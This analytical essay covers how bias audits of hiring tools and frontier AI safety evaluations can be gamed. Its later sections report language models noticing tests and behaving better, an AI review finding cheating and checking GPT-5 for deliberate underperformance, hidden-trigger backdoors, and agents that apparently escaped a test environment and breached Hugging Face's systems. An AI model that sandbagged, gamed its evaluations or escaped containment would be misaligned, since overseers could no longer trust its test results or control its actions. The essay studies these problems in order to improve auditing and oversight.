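In *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed this audit", subject to the limits they listed. They found that the code was correct and that the models did not use race or sex. They also tried to trick the system with manipulated data and failed. The method for filling in missing data affected demographic groups differently, but not enough to change the test results. Nothing in the software stopped an employee from releasing a model without testing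 it for bias. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, safeguards the researchers considered reasonable.

Those limits were substantial. The researchers had agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also did not examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or audit the yearly checks that pymetrics ran on models already in use.

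*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later found a problem in that last area. It analysed about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had scored between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to analyse separately, 10.6 percent had a ratio below 0.8 that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. About a quarter of applications from Black candidates went to such positions.

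This doesn't contradict the Northeastern audit. Before releasing a model, pymetrics tested it on a large, balanced group of past players. The people who apply for a particular job may play differently, so a model can pass that test and still have an adverse impact in use. The company already had records of real applicants in 2020, so auditors with a broader scope could have checked for this. The auditors controlled their tests and findings, but they had agreed on the scope with their client.

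A careful audit can sound broader than it was when someone else describes it. Axios's *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* paraphrased Frida Polli of pymetrics as saying that the Northeastern team had audited the tests to ensure they had no disparate impact on race or gender. The team had checked a procedure for testing models before release. The wording is Axios's, so Polli may have been more precise.

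Ryan Carrier, whose organization ForHumanity offers a course for AI auditors, argued in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that reports from companies like pymetrics and HireVue are "a consulting gig", not audits, because the field has no common standards. His criticism seems too harsh on the Northeastern team, which published its terms and kept its tests secret from the client.

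It would also be a shame if companies concluded from this story that openness is a mistake. The damaging 2026 study was possible only because pymetrics gave independent researchers its data without keeping a right to veto their findings. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the researchers worry their results could discourage other vendors from sharing data.

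### "Passed" in New York

New York City requires audits of covered hiring tools but still lets employers and vendors choose and pay the auditors. Its rule disqualifies an auditor who helped to build or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The audit fee does not count as a financial interest.

In their interviews, Groves and colleagues found that people who work on these audits disagree widely about who is a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed from employers and vendors. A client who finds one auditor too demanding can hire another, so auditors have little leverage.

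The law has no pass mark, but some auditors and vendors announced verdicts. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor, BABL AI, declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. They found no published BABL AI audit that a tool had failed in any respect. The vendor Sense wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit omitted the size of each group and the number of applicants with missing information. Even a perfect audit under this law could not support Sense's claim, because the law covers only race and sex.

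BABL AI's position is more thoughtful than one might expect from its record of passes. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), all affiliated with the firm, argue that an audit should end in a clear verdict so that readers can act on it. They propose that the client test its own tool and the auditor check the evidence against published criteria. They think this makes auditors more impartial, because auditors don't have to judge their own tests, but they accept that testing by the auditor may protect better against rubber-stamping.

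Few job applicants would guess that, under this method, "passed" can mean that the client's testing met the criteria rather than that the tool treats groups alike. The absence of published failures is weak evidence that BABL AI is lenient, because a client that fails may fix the problem before publishing or never publish the result. But if every published audit is a pass, a reader learns from "passed" only that someone audited the tool.

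### A randomized trial in Gujarat

None of these cases shows what the auditors would have reported if someone else had paid them. The best evidence on this comes from industrial pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. It involved 473 plants that had to submit yearly pollution audits by state-approved auditors. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

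The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, while the rest kept the old one. In the new system, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians later remeasured some of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain as honest error. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems were more truthful under the new one, so a lack of skill can't be the main reason for the false reports.

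Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the heaviest polluters made the largest cuts.

This is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. It is weaker evidence about the effect of payment alone, because the new system changed four things at once. The remeasurements might have made auditors more honest even if the plants had kept paying them.

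The results might also apply only partly to bias audits. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the limits, but an employer in New York can publish a low impact ratio and keep using the tool, so honest audits would put less pressure on employers to improve. A pollution auditor also takes samples at the plant, while a bias auditor usually works with records that the client supplies. If the client chooses those records selectively, even an honest auditor who calculates the ratio correctly will report a misleading result.

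A city could copy the experiment by collecting a fee from employers, assigning the auditors itself and rechecking some audits against the original records. The Justice Department's say over Meta's choice of Guidehouse was a small step in this direction.

### The comparison with financial auditing

Companies also pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, and investors still rely on those audits. Lam and colleagues use financial auditing as their model. They count an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays it but rigorous safeguards prevent conflicts of interest. These safeguards could include a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, standard criteria and government selection of auditors.

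A fee does not make an audit worthless, and the pymetrics audit supports this view. But finance acquired many of its safeguards after client-paid auditing failed badly. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees as well as audit fees. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which set up a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and restricted the consulting they could sell to audit clients. It also put independent directors, instead of managers, in charge of hiring the auditors.

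Bias auditing in New York has no comparable inspector and no agreed professional standards. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strong safeguards for AI audits are only starting to emerge. Official approval of auditors would probably not be enough, because Gujarat's auditors had it when they were reporting false readings. The success of financial auditing is therefore a good reason to build similar safeguards before trusting bias audits that clients pay for.

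Financial reporting rules also limit how a company can present the result. The auditor's opinion follows a standard form, and a listed company must include it in full with its annual accounts. A similar rule for bias audits would require any company that cites an audit to print the auditor's own statement of what it covered and left out, which would cost little. HireVue's announcement would have had to include ORCAA's caveat that the audited use was not necessarily representative. The rule would have done less for pymetrics, because its auditors had already published their limits and the problem was a relevant question that nobody had asked.

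## What an auditor can detect from outside

An auditor who asks the right question still has to answer it from a limited number of observations. If the company is honest, this is an ordinary sampling problem, and the auditor can calculate in advance how many people to test. But a larger sample may not help if the company is dishonest.

### Sampling an honest company

Suppose a hiring tool advances about 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women. An auditor wants to estimate this difference to within 2 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, by testing *n* randomly chosen men and *n* randomly chosen women. The margin of error is:

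margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. With rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.49/n), or 1.372/√n. For a margin of 0.02, √n must be 68.6, so the auditor needs about 4,700 people in each group.

With 4,700 people per group, an auditor could not tell whether this tool meets the four-fifths rule, because the 95 percent range for its impact ratio would run from about 0.76 to 0.84. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people, about 18,800 per group.

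Somebody therefore has to decide whether the auditor must prove a violation or the company must prove compliance. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. For example, a rule might allow a difference of 10 points, and an audit of 1,000 men and 1,000 women might measure 12, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 16. If the law presumes that the company complies, the company passes, because the auditor has not ruled out a difference below 10. If the company has to prove compliance, it fails on the same data.

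Seeing inside the software adds little to an auditor's estimate of the gap between two groups. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, built 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes or no. They then trained auditing programs to estimate each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 of its outputs. For the larger auditing programs, more outputs cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while access to the classifiers' internal calculations cut it by only 1 to 3. The gap is the difference between the two groups' average outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

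### Why flexible models are hard to audit

A company that knows about an audit can influence what the auditor sees, and the margin of error does not account for this. In an audit of 400 people, half from each group, just two false answers can shift the measured difference between the groups by one percentage point.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for a stronger guarantee than a margin of error. It assumes that the company must keep the answers it gave the auditor, who can repeat a question, but may later treat everyone else differently. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses, but not the model itself. The remaining uncertainty is the largest difference between the fairness gaps of any two models of that type that match every recorded answer.

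Simple models leave little uncertainty. If a lender approves everyone above some income, one approval at $40,000 tells the auditor that the lender also approves everyone who earns more, and a few well-chosen questions will locate the cut-off. But if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, its answer about one applicant reveals nothing about the next. Godinot and colleagues prove that in this case the remaining uncertainty is:

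2 − (share of the first group questioned + share of the second group questioned)

The gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so if the range of possible gaps is 2 wide, the auditor has ruled nothing out. Questioning 10 percent of each group narrows the range to 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 would require questioning 95 percent. Only the number of people questioned in each group matters, so no strategy for choosing them beats random sampling.

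The result matters for large models because many of them can fit arbitrary training data and still predict well on new cases, and Godinot and colleagues extend their proof to such models. They also tested 500 versions of four common types of model on three datasets, querying the models about 10 percent of the people in each dataset. More flexible models left more uncertainty, which came close to the maximum of 2 on two of the datasets.

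On the two larger datasets, the versions that predicted best were mostly easy to audit, so a company that cares only about accuracy would tend to choose an auditable model. But a dishonest company would usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy by choosing the least auditable version. All of these models were small, and the case for applying the result to chatbots depends on the theorem.

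The sampling calculation still holds despite the theorem. Testing 4,700 people per group gives a good estimate for the system that produced the answers, but almost no assurance about what a flexible system could do to people outside the sample.

### How much bias an audit leaves possible

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much bias remains possible after even the best audit of a given size. They assume that the company's model has unlimited flexibility. The gap could then grow by at least:

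(N − B)/s

*B* is the number of people the auditor questions, *s* is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of people for whom the opposite decision would widen the gap. If a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, *N* is the 500 rejected men plus the 400 advanced women, or 900. If the auditor questions 300 people, the gap can still grow by 0.6, from 0.1 to 0.7.

This assumes that all 300 come from those 900. A random 300 would include only about 135 of them, and the gap could reach about 0.87. Choosing the 300 well seems to beat random sampling after all, but only for bias against women. The well-chosen sample would allow a gap of up to 1 in women's favour, compared with about 0.84 for the random sample. The total range is 1.7 in both cases, as Godinot and colleagues' formula requires.

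In the experiments, ordinary models left much less room for bias than the formula allows. With logistic regression on the COMPAS data, for example, little further bias was possible once the audit covered more than about 50 people. Larger audits reduced the room for bias but did not eliminate it. The formula therefore describes the worst case and is a poor prediction of what a typical company could do.

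### A second source of data

An auditor can detect some false answers by collecting evidence that the company does not control. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes comparing the answers a company gives through its official audit channel with the decisions that ordinary users receive. The paper proves that an auditor with only the official channel cannot detect false answers that meet the fairness threshold, however many questions it asks.

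The two sources need not match perfectly. In one example, the official channel records each applicant's sex, but ordinary applications contain only names. The auditor guesses sex from the first name and is right 94.2 percent of the time. In 127 comparisons, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor raises an alarm only if there are more mismatches than wrong guesses can explain. A second theorem gives the chance of detection, which rises with the share of false answers and with the accuracy of the guesses.

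In one simulation, a company's true impact ratio was 0.24, but its official answers produced a ratio that just reached 0.8. An auditor who used 127 of 750 questions for comparisons caught the company 70 percent of the time. About 340 comparisons made detection almost certain but left fewer questions for measuring the ratio.

These results assume that the company cannot tell the auditor from ordinary users. The auditor must also get the error rate of the guesses from an independent source, because a company that supplied this figure could make the test useless.

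### Private knowledge and hidden questions

Sometimes an auditor has no second source but knows the correct answer in some cases. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the auditor holds a private set of such cases and that an honest company's model would get most of them right.

If the auditor's records mark 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women as qualified, any set of answers with equal selection rates must contradict at least 100 of the 2,000 records, or 5 percent. That many errors would look suspicious if good models are normally wrong 2 percent of the time, but not if they are normally wrong 15 percent of the time. The paper's main theorem gives the probability of detection, which rises as the disparity in the auditor's records grows relative to the error the auditor tolerates, and is zero if the records contain no disparity.

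The auditor must keep its comparison cases private. If the company knows all of them, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so a public dataset offers no protection.

In simulations with census records and celebrity photographs, companies could hide disparities of 10 to 20 percentage points. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions eliminated the hidden disparity in only one of four tests, smile recognition. That task is easy, so the auditor could treat even a few errors as suspicious.

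The method could also punish an honest company, because one that had equalized its selection rates would contradict the same 100 records as one that was lying. The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that an honest company's model always fits the auditor's data, but a regulator could not safely assume that.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that hides the questions from the company. The company commits to answers for a large set of cases, and cryptography lets the auditor read some of them without revealing which. Because the company doesn't know which answers will be read, it must falsify a larger share of them to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. The auditor already knows the true answers to a few cases and compares them with the company's. If 2 percent of the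 company's answers are false, checking 20 known cases has a 33 percent chance of exposing at least one false answer. If 10 percent are false, the chance is 88 percent.

On three datasets, this roughly doubled the chance of detection in most settings. With 50 known answers, the chance rose from 68 to 90 percent for racial disparity in the COMPAS data. It rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent in a dataset where the smaller group made up 8 percent of cases.

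The doubling depends on how the researchers set up the comparison. In the ordinary audit, the simulated company concealed half of its disparity. When the questions were hidden, it concealed the whole disparity to be safe, which took about twice the share of false answers. A company willing to risk failing might falsify fewer answers, and the auditor would then gain less from hiding the questions.

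### Seeing inside the model

All of these methods use black-box access, which lets an auditor see only a system's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that large AI systems accept too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures, such as a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. They also cannot test a model separately from the filters around it, so they may not know whether the model is safe or a filter is catching its harmful answers. A system can also pass simple statistical tests for discrimination even though its internal reasoning is biased.

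Casper and colleagues want auditors to have white-box access, which includes being able to inspect the numbers a model learned in training and to train it further. Further training can reveal dangerous abilities that a model does not normally display. They also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have. It protects trade secrets, lets the auditor reuse the same test after the company changes its software, and makes it indisputable that the system produced the result. They accept that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more access. The two papers mainly disagree about how often audits need more.

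Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that what an auditor can detect from outside depends on the question. They trained programs to detect false answers from 1,500 small classifiers and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Programs that saw only the classifiers' yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many they saw. Access to the classifiers' internal calculations raised the average to about 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

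They also trained programs to detect lies by four large language models. The programs averaged 0.90 when trained on 3,000 transcripts with no internal access, and 0.92 when trained on only 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer. A little access can therefore make up for having thousands fewer transcripts. But programs with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on other types, so an auditor could not rely on them to catch an unfamiliar type of lie.

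Even an auditor with the code and training data may not detect d-hacking. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) points out that an auditor who retrains the chosen model will get the same model, without learning how many others the company tried and rejected. Auditors of frontier models rarely get the code and training data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessors often have only black-box access, at the developer's discretion.

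### Whether the audited system is the deployed one

None of these methods guarantees that the system an auditor examined is the one that customers use. White-box access can show in detail how one model works while the company runs a different one for customers. Cryptography can prove that a company did not change its answers during an audit, but not that its live system produced them. Comparing two sources comes closest, because one of them is the live system. But the result covers only the period when the auditor collected the data, and even an honest company may update its software the following week.

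Godinot and colleagues note that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarization, and that data TikTok supplied to researchers did not match what its users saw. Neither case proves that anyone meant to mislead the researchers.

Their most serious case involves Meta's searchable library of advertisements. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and deleted what those searches would find, instead of screening for scams systematically. Reuters based its story on documents, so it is much stronger evidence of deliberate gaming than a mismatch in the data would be.

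Auditors sometimes know that they cannot test the relevant system. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, but they could not query the main model involved. By contrast, auditors who test a hiring tool through a channel that the vendor set up may have no way to tell whether they are testing the relevant system.

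## Which safety tests frontier developers run and report

Frontier developers mostly test their own models, so they don't have to find out which system they are examining, as an outside auditor does. They also have more control over the result than an employer in New York does. Before a release, a developer decides what level of ability would be dangerous, picks tests for that ability, chooses which version of the model to test and writes the report. It also decides how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails a task with a plain prompt may succeed with better tools, more attempts or extra training, so a half-hearted effort makes the model look safer than it is.

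Each of these decisions has a rough counterpart in a bias audit:

| Developer's decision | How it could flatter the result | Counterpart in a bias audit |
|---|---|---|
| Danger threshold | Setting it just above what the model can do | The 0.8 line, and the rule on which tools need an audit |
| Tests | Leaving out the ones most likely to reveal a danger | The choice of fairness metric and data |
| Elicitation | Trying few prompts, tools or attempts | A token search for a less discriminatory alternative |
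| Model version | Testing one version and releasing another | Auditing one product and advertising the whole range |
| Report | Omitting caveats | HireVue's announcement |

Frontier developers have largely set their own safety thresholds, although new laws require some of them to publish their safety policies. In the fairness cases, by contrast, New York City wrote the formula, and Meta needed the Justice Department's agreement on its targets.

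Nobody has shown that a frontier developer deliberately faked a safety test, though there is good evidence that developers have gamed rankings of ability. The known problems in safety reports are weak tests and favourable wording, and it is not known whether these were intentional.

### Differences from a bias audit

Developers test models for abilities that would make a catastrophe possible, because catastrophes themselves are too rare to count. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing one in a given year, a year without a catastrophe is 99 percent likely. For a harmless model it is certain, so a quiet year hardly helps to tell the two apart. In hiring, anyone with the records can count how many men and women a tool advanced. Ability tests are therefore a less direct measure of safety than an impact ratio is of fairness.

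Ordinary use does reveal something about a model's abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used such evidence to assess Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That kind of evidence doesn't exist for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

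Developers also want to advertise how capable their models are, whereas no employer wants to advertise a low impact ratio. This discourages developers from understating abilities that customers pay for, such as programming. It deters them less from understating skills that nobody advertises, such as making biological weapons, and it gives no protection against gaming honesty tests, because developers want a good score on those for both commercial and safety reasons.

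A developer could also try harder on some tests than on others. If a model succeeds at a task on 10 percent of attempts, it has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A developer could allow 20 attempts on a programming benchmark and one on a test for a dangerous skill, and both results would be genuine. This is only a possibility, but outsiders could check for it if developers published the effort they put into each test.

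Because there are few frontier developers, evaluators can scrutinize each one more closely than a city agency could scrutinize hundreds of employers. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's most detailed assessment so far, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

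A language model may pick up on signs that a scenario is a test and behave better than it otherwise would, so even an honest developer can publish a misleading result. A résumé-scoring program, by contrast, will normally give the same résumé the same score whether an applicant or an auditor submits it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

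When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, though the review found many cases of cheating on the tests. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but this added confidence depends on the answers being accurate.

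### Rankings of ability

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model, taking into account the strength of its opponents.

In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The score came from a different version, which Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement labelled that version experimental, but Arena's organizers said Meta should have made the customization clearer. It seems fair to call this deliberate gaming of a ranking, because Meta prepared a special version and used its score to promote another. The label is some evidence that Meta did not intend to deceive, though many readers would have missed it.

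In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few companies, most notably Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon, test many model versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

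The arithmetic is the same as for a lender that tests many models and reports the fairest. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will, on average, score about two standard deviations above its true level. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a 20-point lead, which on the Arena's scale corresponds to winning about 53 percent of votes against an equal opponent. This small edge could matter near the top of a close ranking.

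Companies whose models appear more often on the site also collect more of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. When they raised the share of this data in a model's training set from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on a test set built from similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They consider this gain overfitting to the site rather than a general improvement.

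Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, and they disclose that Cohere tested private versions of its own as part of the study. There are also good reasons to test unfinished models on real users, and the site allowed it. It is unknown whether Meta tested 27 versions to inflate its score or to develop a better model. Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private versions, such as to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score. Publishing every score would make the motive less important, because readers could see how many versions a company tested to get its best score.

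In both cases the incentive was to make a model look more capable. A developer trying to stay below a danger threshold would need to make its model look less capable, so the leaderboard cases are only indirect evidence about safety tests. They do show that a large developer will carefully choose which version and scores to present when the rules let it.

### Safety benchmarks that measured general ability

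A developer can also report progress on safety without doing any safety work if the benchmark mostly measures how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to detect this, using a capabilities score for each model. They took the results of 26 chatbots on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, converted them to a common scale, and found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. Each model's capabilities score was its value on this combination, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation.

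The last step was to compare how the models ranked on capabilities with how they ranked on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on safety. Two models' ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The capabilities ranking predicts the safety ranking almost perfectly.

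Researchers used two benchmarks, the conversation test MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, to measure how well a model meets human preferences. Their correlations with general capability were 0.79 for MT-Bench and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so by this measure the two "alignment" benchmarks were hard to distinguish from ordinary capability tests. A developer could have raised its score on either by training a larger model and then announced the increase as progress on safety.

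If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capabilities, a better score is poor evidence of extra safety work. The benchmark can still be useful, since more capable models may really be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, because a test of nothing in particular would also have one. They showed that safetywashing was possible but didn't show that any company had done it on purpose, and the models they studied are long out of date.

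Some of the same researchers later helped build MASK, an honesty benchmark published in 2025 that tries to separate honesty from knowledge. It records a model's answer under neutral conditions, then pressures the model to say something else. It counts a contradiction between the two answers as a lie, so it doesn't penalize a model for being sincerely mistaken.

xAI, the developer founded by Elon Musk, then made MASK part of its safety policy. Under the risk management framework it published in August 2025, a model could be deployed if its rate of dishonesty on MASK was below one half. This is a lenient standard, since it would allow a model that lied in 49 percent of the scenarios. It is also a narrow one, because a model that tells the truth in these scenarios might still be dangerous in others. And since the benchmark is public, a developer could train its model to do well on it without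 making the model more honest elsewhere.

The policy's one real advantage is that an outsider can run the same test and compare the result with a stated number. Nobody has shown that xAI tuned a model to pass, so gaming this threshold is only a possibility. The more obvious objection is to the threshold xAI chose.

### A survey of sixteen employees

When a model becomes too capable for the existing tests, a developer may have to rely on judgment. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. One fear is that a model able to do AI research could speed up AI development beyond what people can manage. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that the tests could no longer rule out the danger, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

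The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the survey would have unanimously found the model below the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely" for a chance below 1 percent.

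Five employees initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no.

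Following up only with these five could bias the result even if nobody pressured them. If two employees misread the question and overstate the model's ability, while two others misread it and understate it, contacting only those with worrying answers corrects the overstatements but not the understatements. METR considered this a minor issue and saw no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The wording may have had a similar effect, since the key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see".

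METR concluded that the risk report's evidence was inadequate, but it agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own test results and the record of public use. Anthropic's intent is unknown, but carelessness is more likely than deliberate misreporting. The company had already disclosed the five initial answers when it released the model, it gave METR the information that exposed the miscount, and METR expected it to correct the report. The survey is still a poor way to decide whether a model is dangerous, because the respondents work for the company that wants to release it.

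### Changing the threshold

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument covered only full automation. Progress could still become dangerously fast if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 includes a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) summarizes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is causing the speedup, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

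The policy took effect in the same month as the cut-off for the models covered by Anthropic's August report, which lists updated thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. A developer that revises a threshold so close to a decision may already know roughly how its model will score, and could adjust the threshold to suit the result. The timing alone is weak evidence of this, and the updated threshold for AI research addresses a criticism that METR made in May, as one would hope from a developer acting in good faith. Developers could remove much of the suspicion by reporting each result under both the old and new thresholds.

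A developer that sets a threshold for its rate of progress can still choose which earlier period to compare against. Suppose the threshold is a doubling, and Anthropic's models now gain 30 points a year on some index. The threshold is met if the company compares this with a period when they gained 15 points a year, but not if it picks one when they gained 17, which gives a ratio of only 1.76. Auditors in New York can similarly raise an impact ratio by choosing a different comparison group.

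### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this version with the private one Anthropic gave METR. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

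In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had by July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold that Anthropic intended as an early warning.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clearly defined goals. According to Bot Mutiny, a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. On METR's main measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of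 the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

The choice of models also affected the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when recent models that Anthropic had used internally were added. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

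METR's October estimate doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong, because progress may have sped up in between. The private version of the report is better evidence, because it shows that Anthropic knew it might already have passed the threshold and chose public wording that made this sound less likely than it was.

The company has a reasonable defence, though. The sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic also told the public it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. A company determined to hide the discrepancy would probably not have given the private version to an outside evaluator who could publish a criticism. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August one revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Anthropic's intent is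 therefore unknown. The case resembles HireVue's announcement, which left out caveats the company had.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. That same week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. This was a proper application of the policy, which counts expectations as well as observations. But it makes the August statement look less informative, because readers needed to know what the company expected as well as how fast it was already moving.

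### What the reviewers could publish

METR began reviewing Anthropic's reports with a pilot in 2025. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on both redacted and unredacted drafts. It acknowledged at the time that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

In the reviews that followed, Anthropic could veto publication. It still had this power over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a short review published in October and based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic used neither its veto nor its right to redact, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But outsiders would not have seen a vetoed review, just as they do not see a bias audit that an employer decides not to post.

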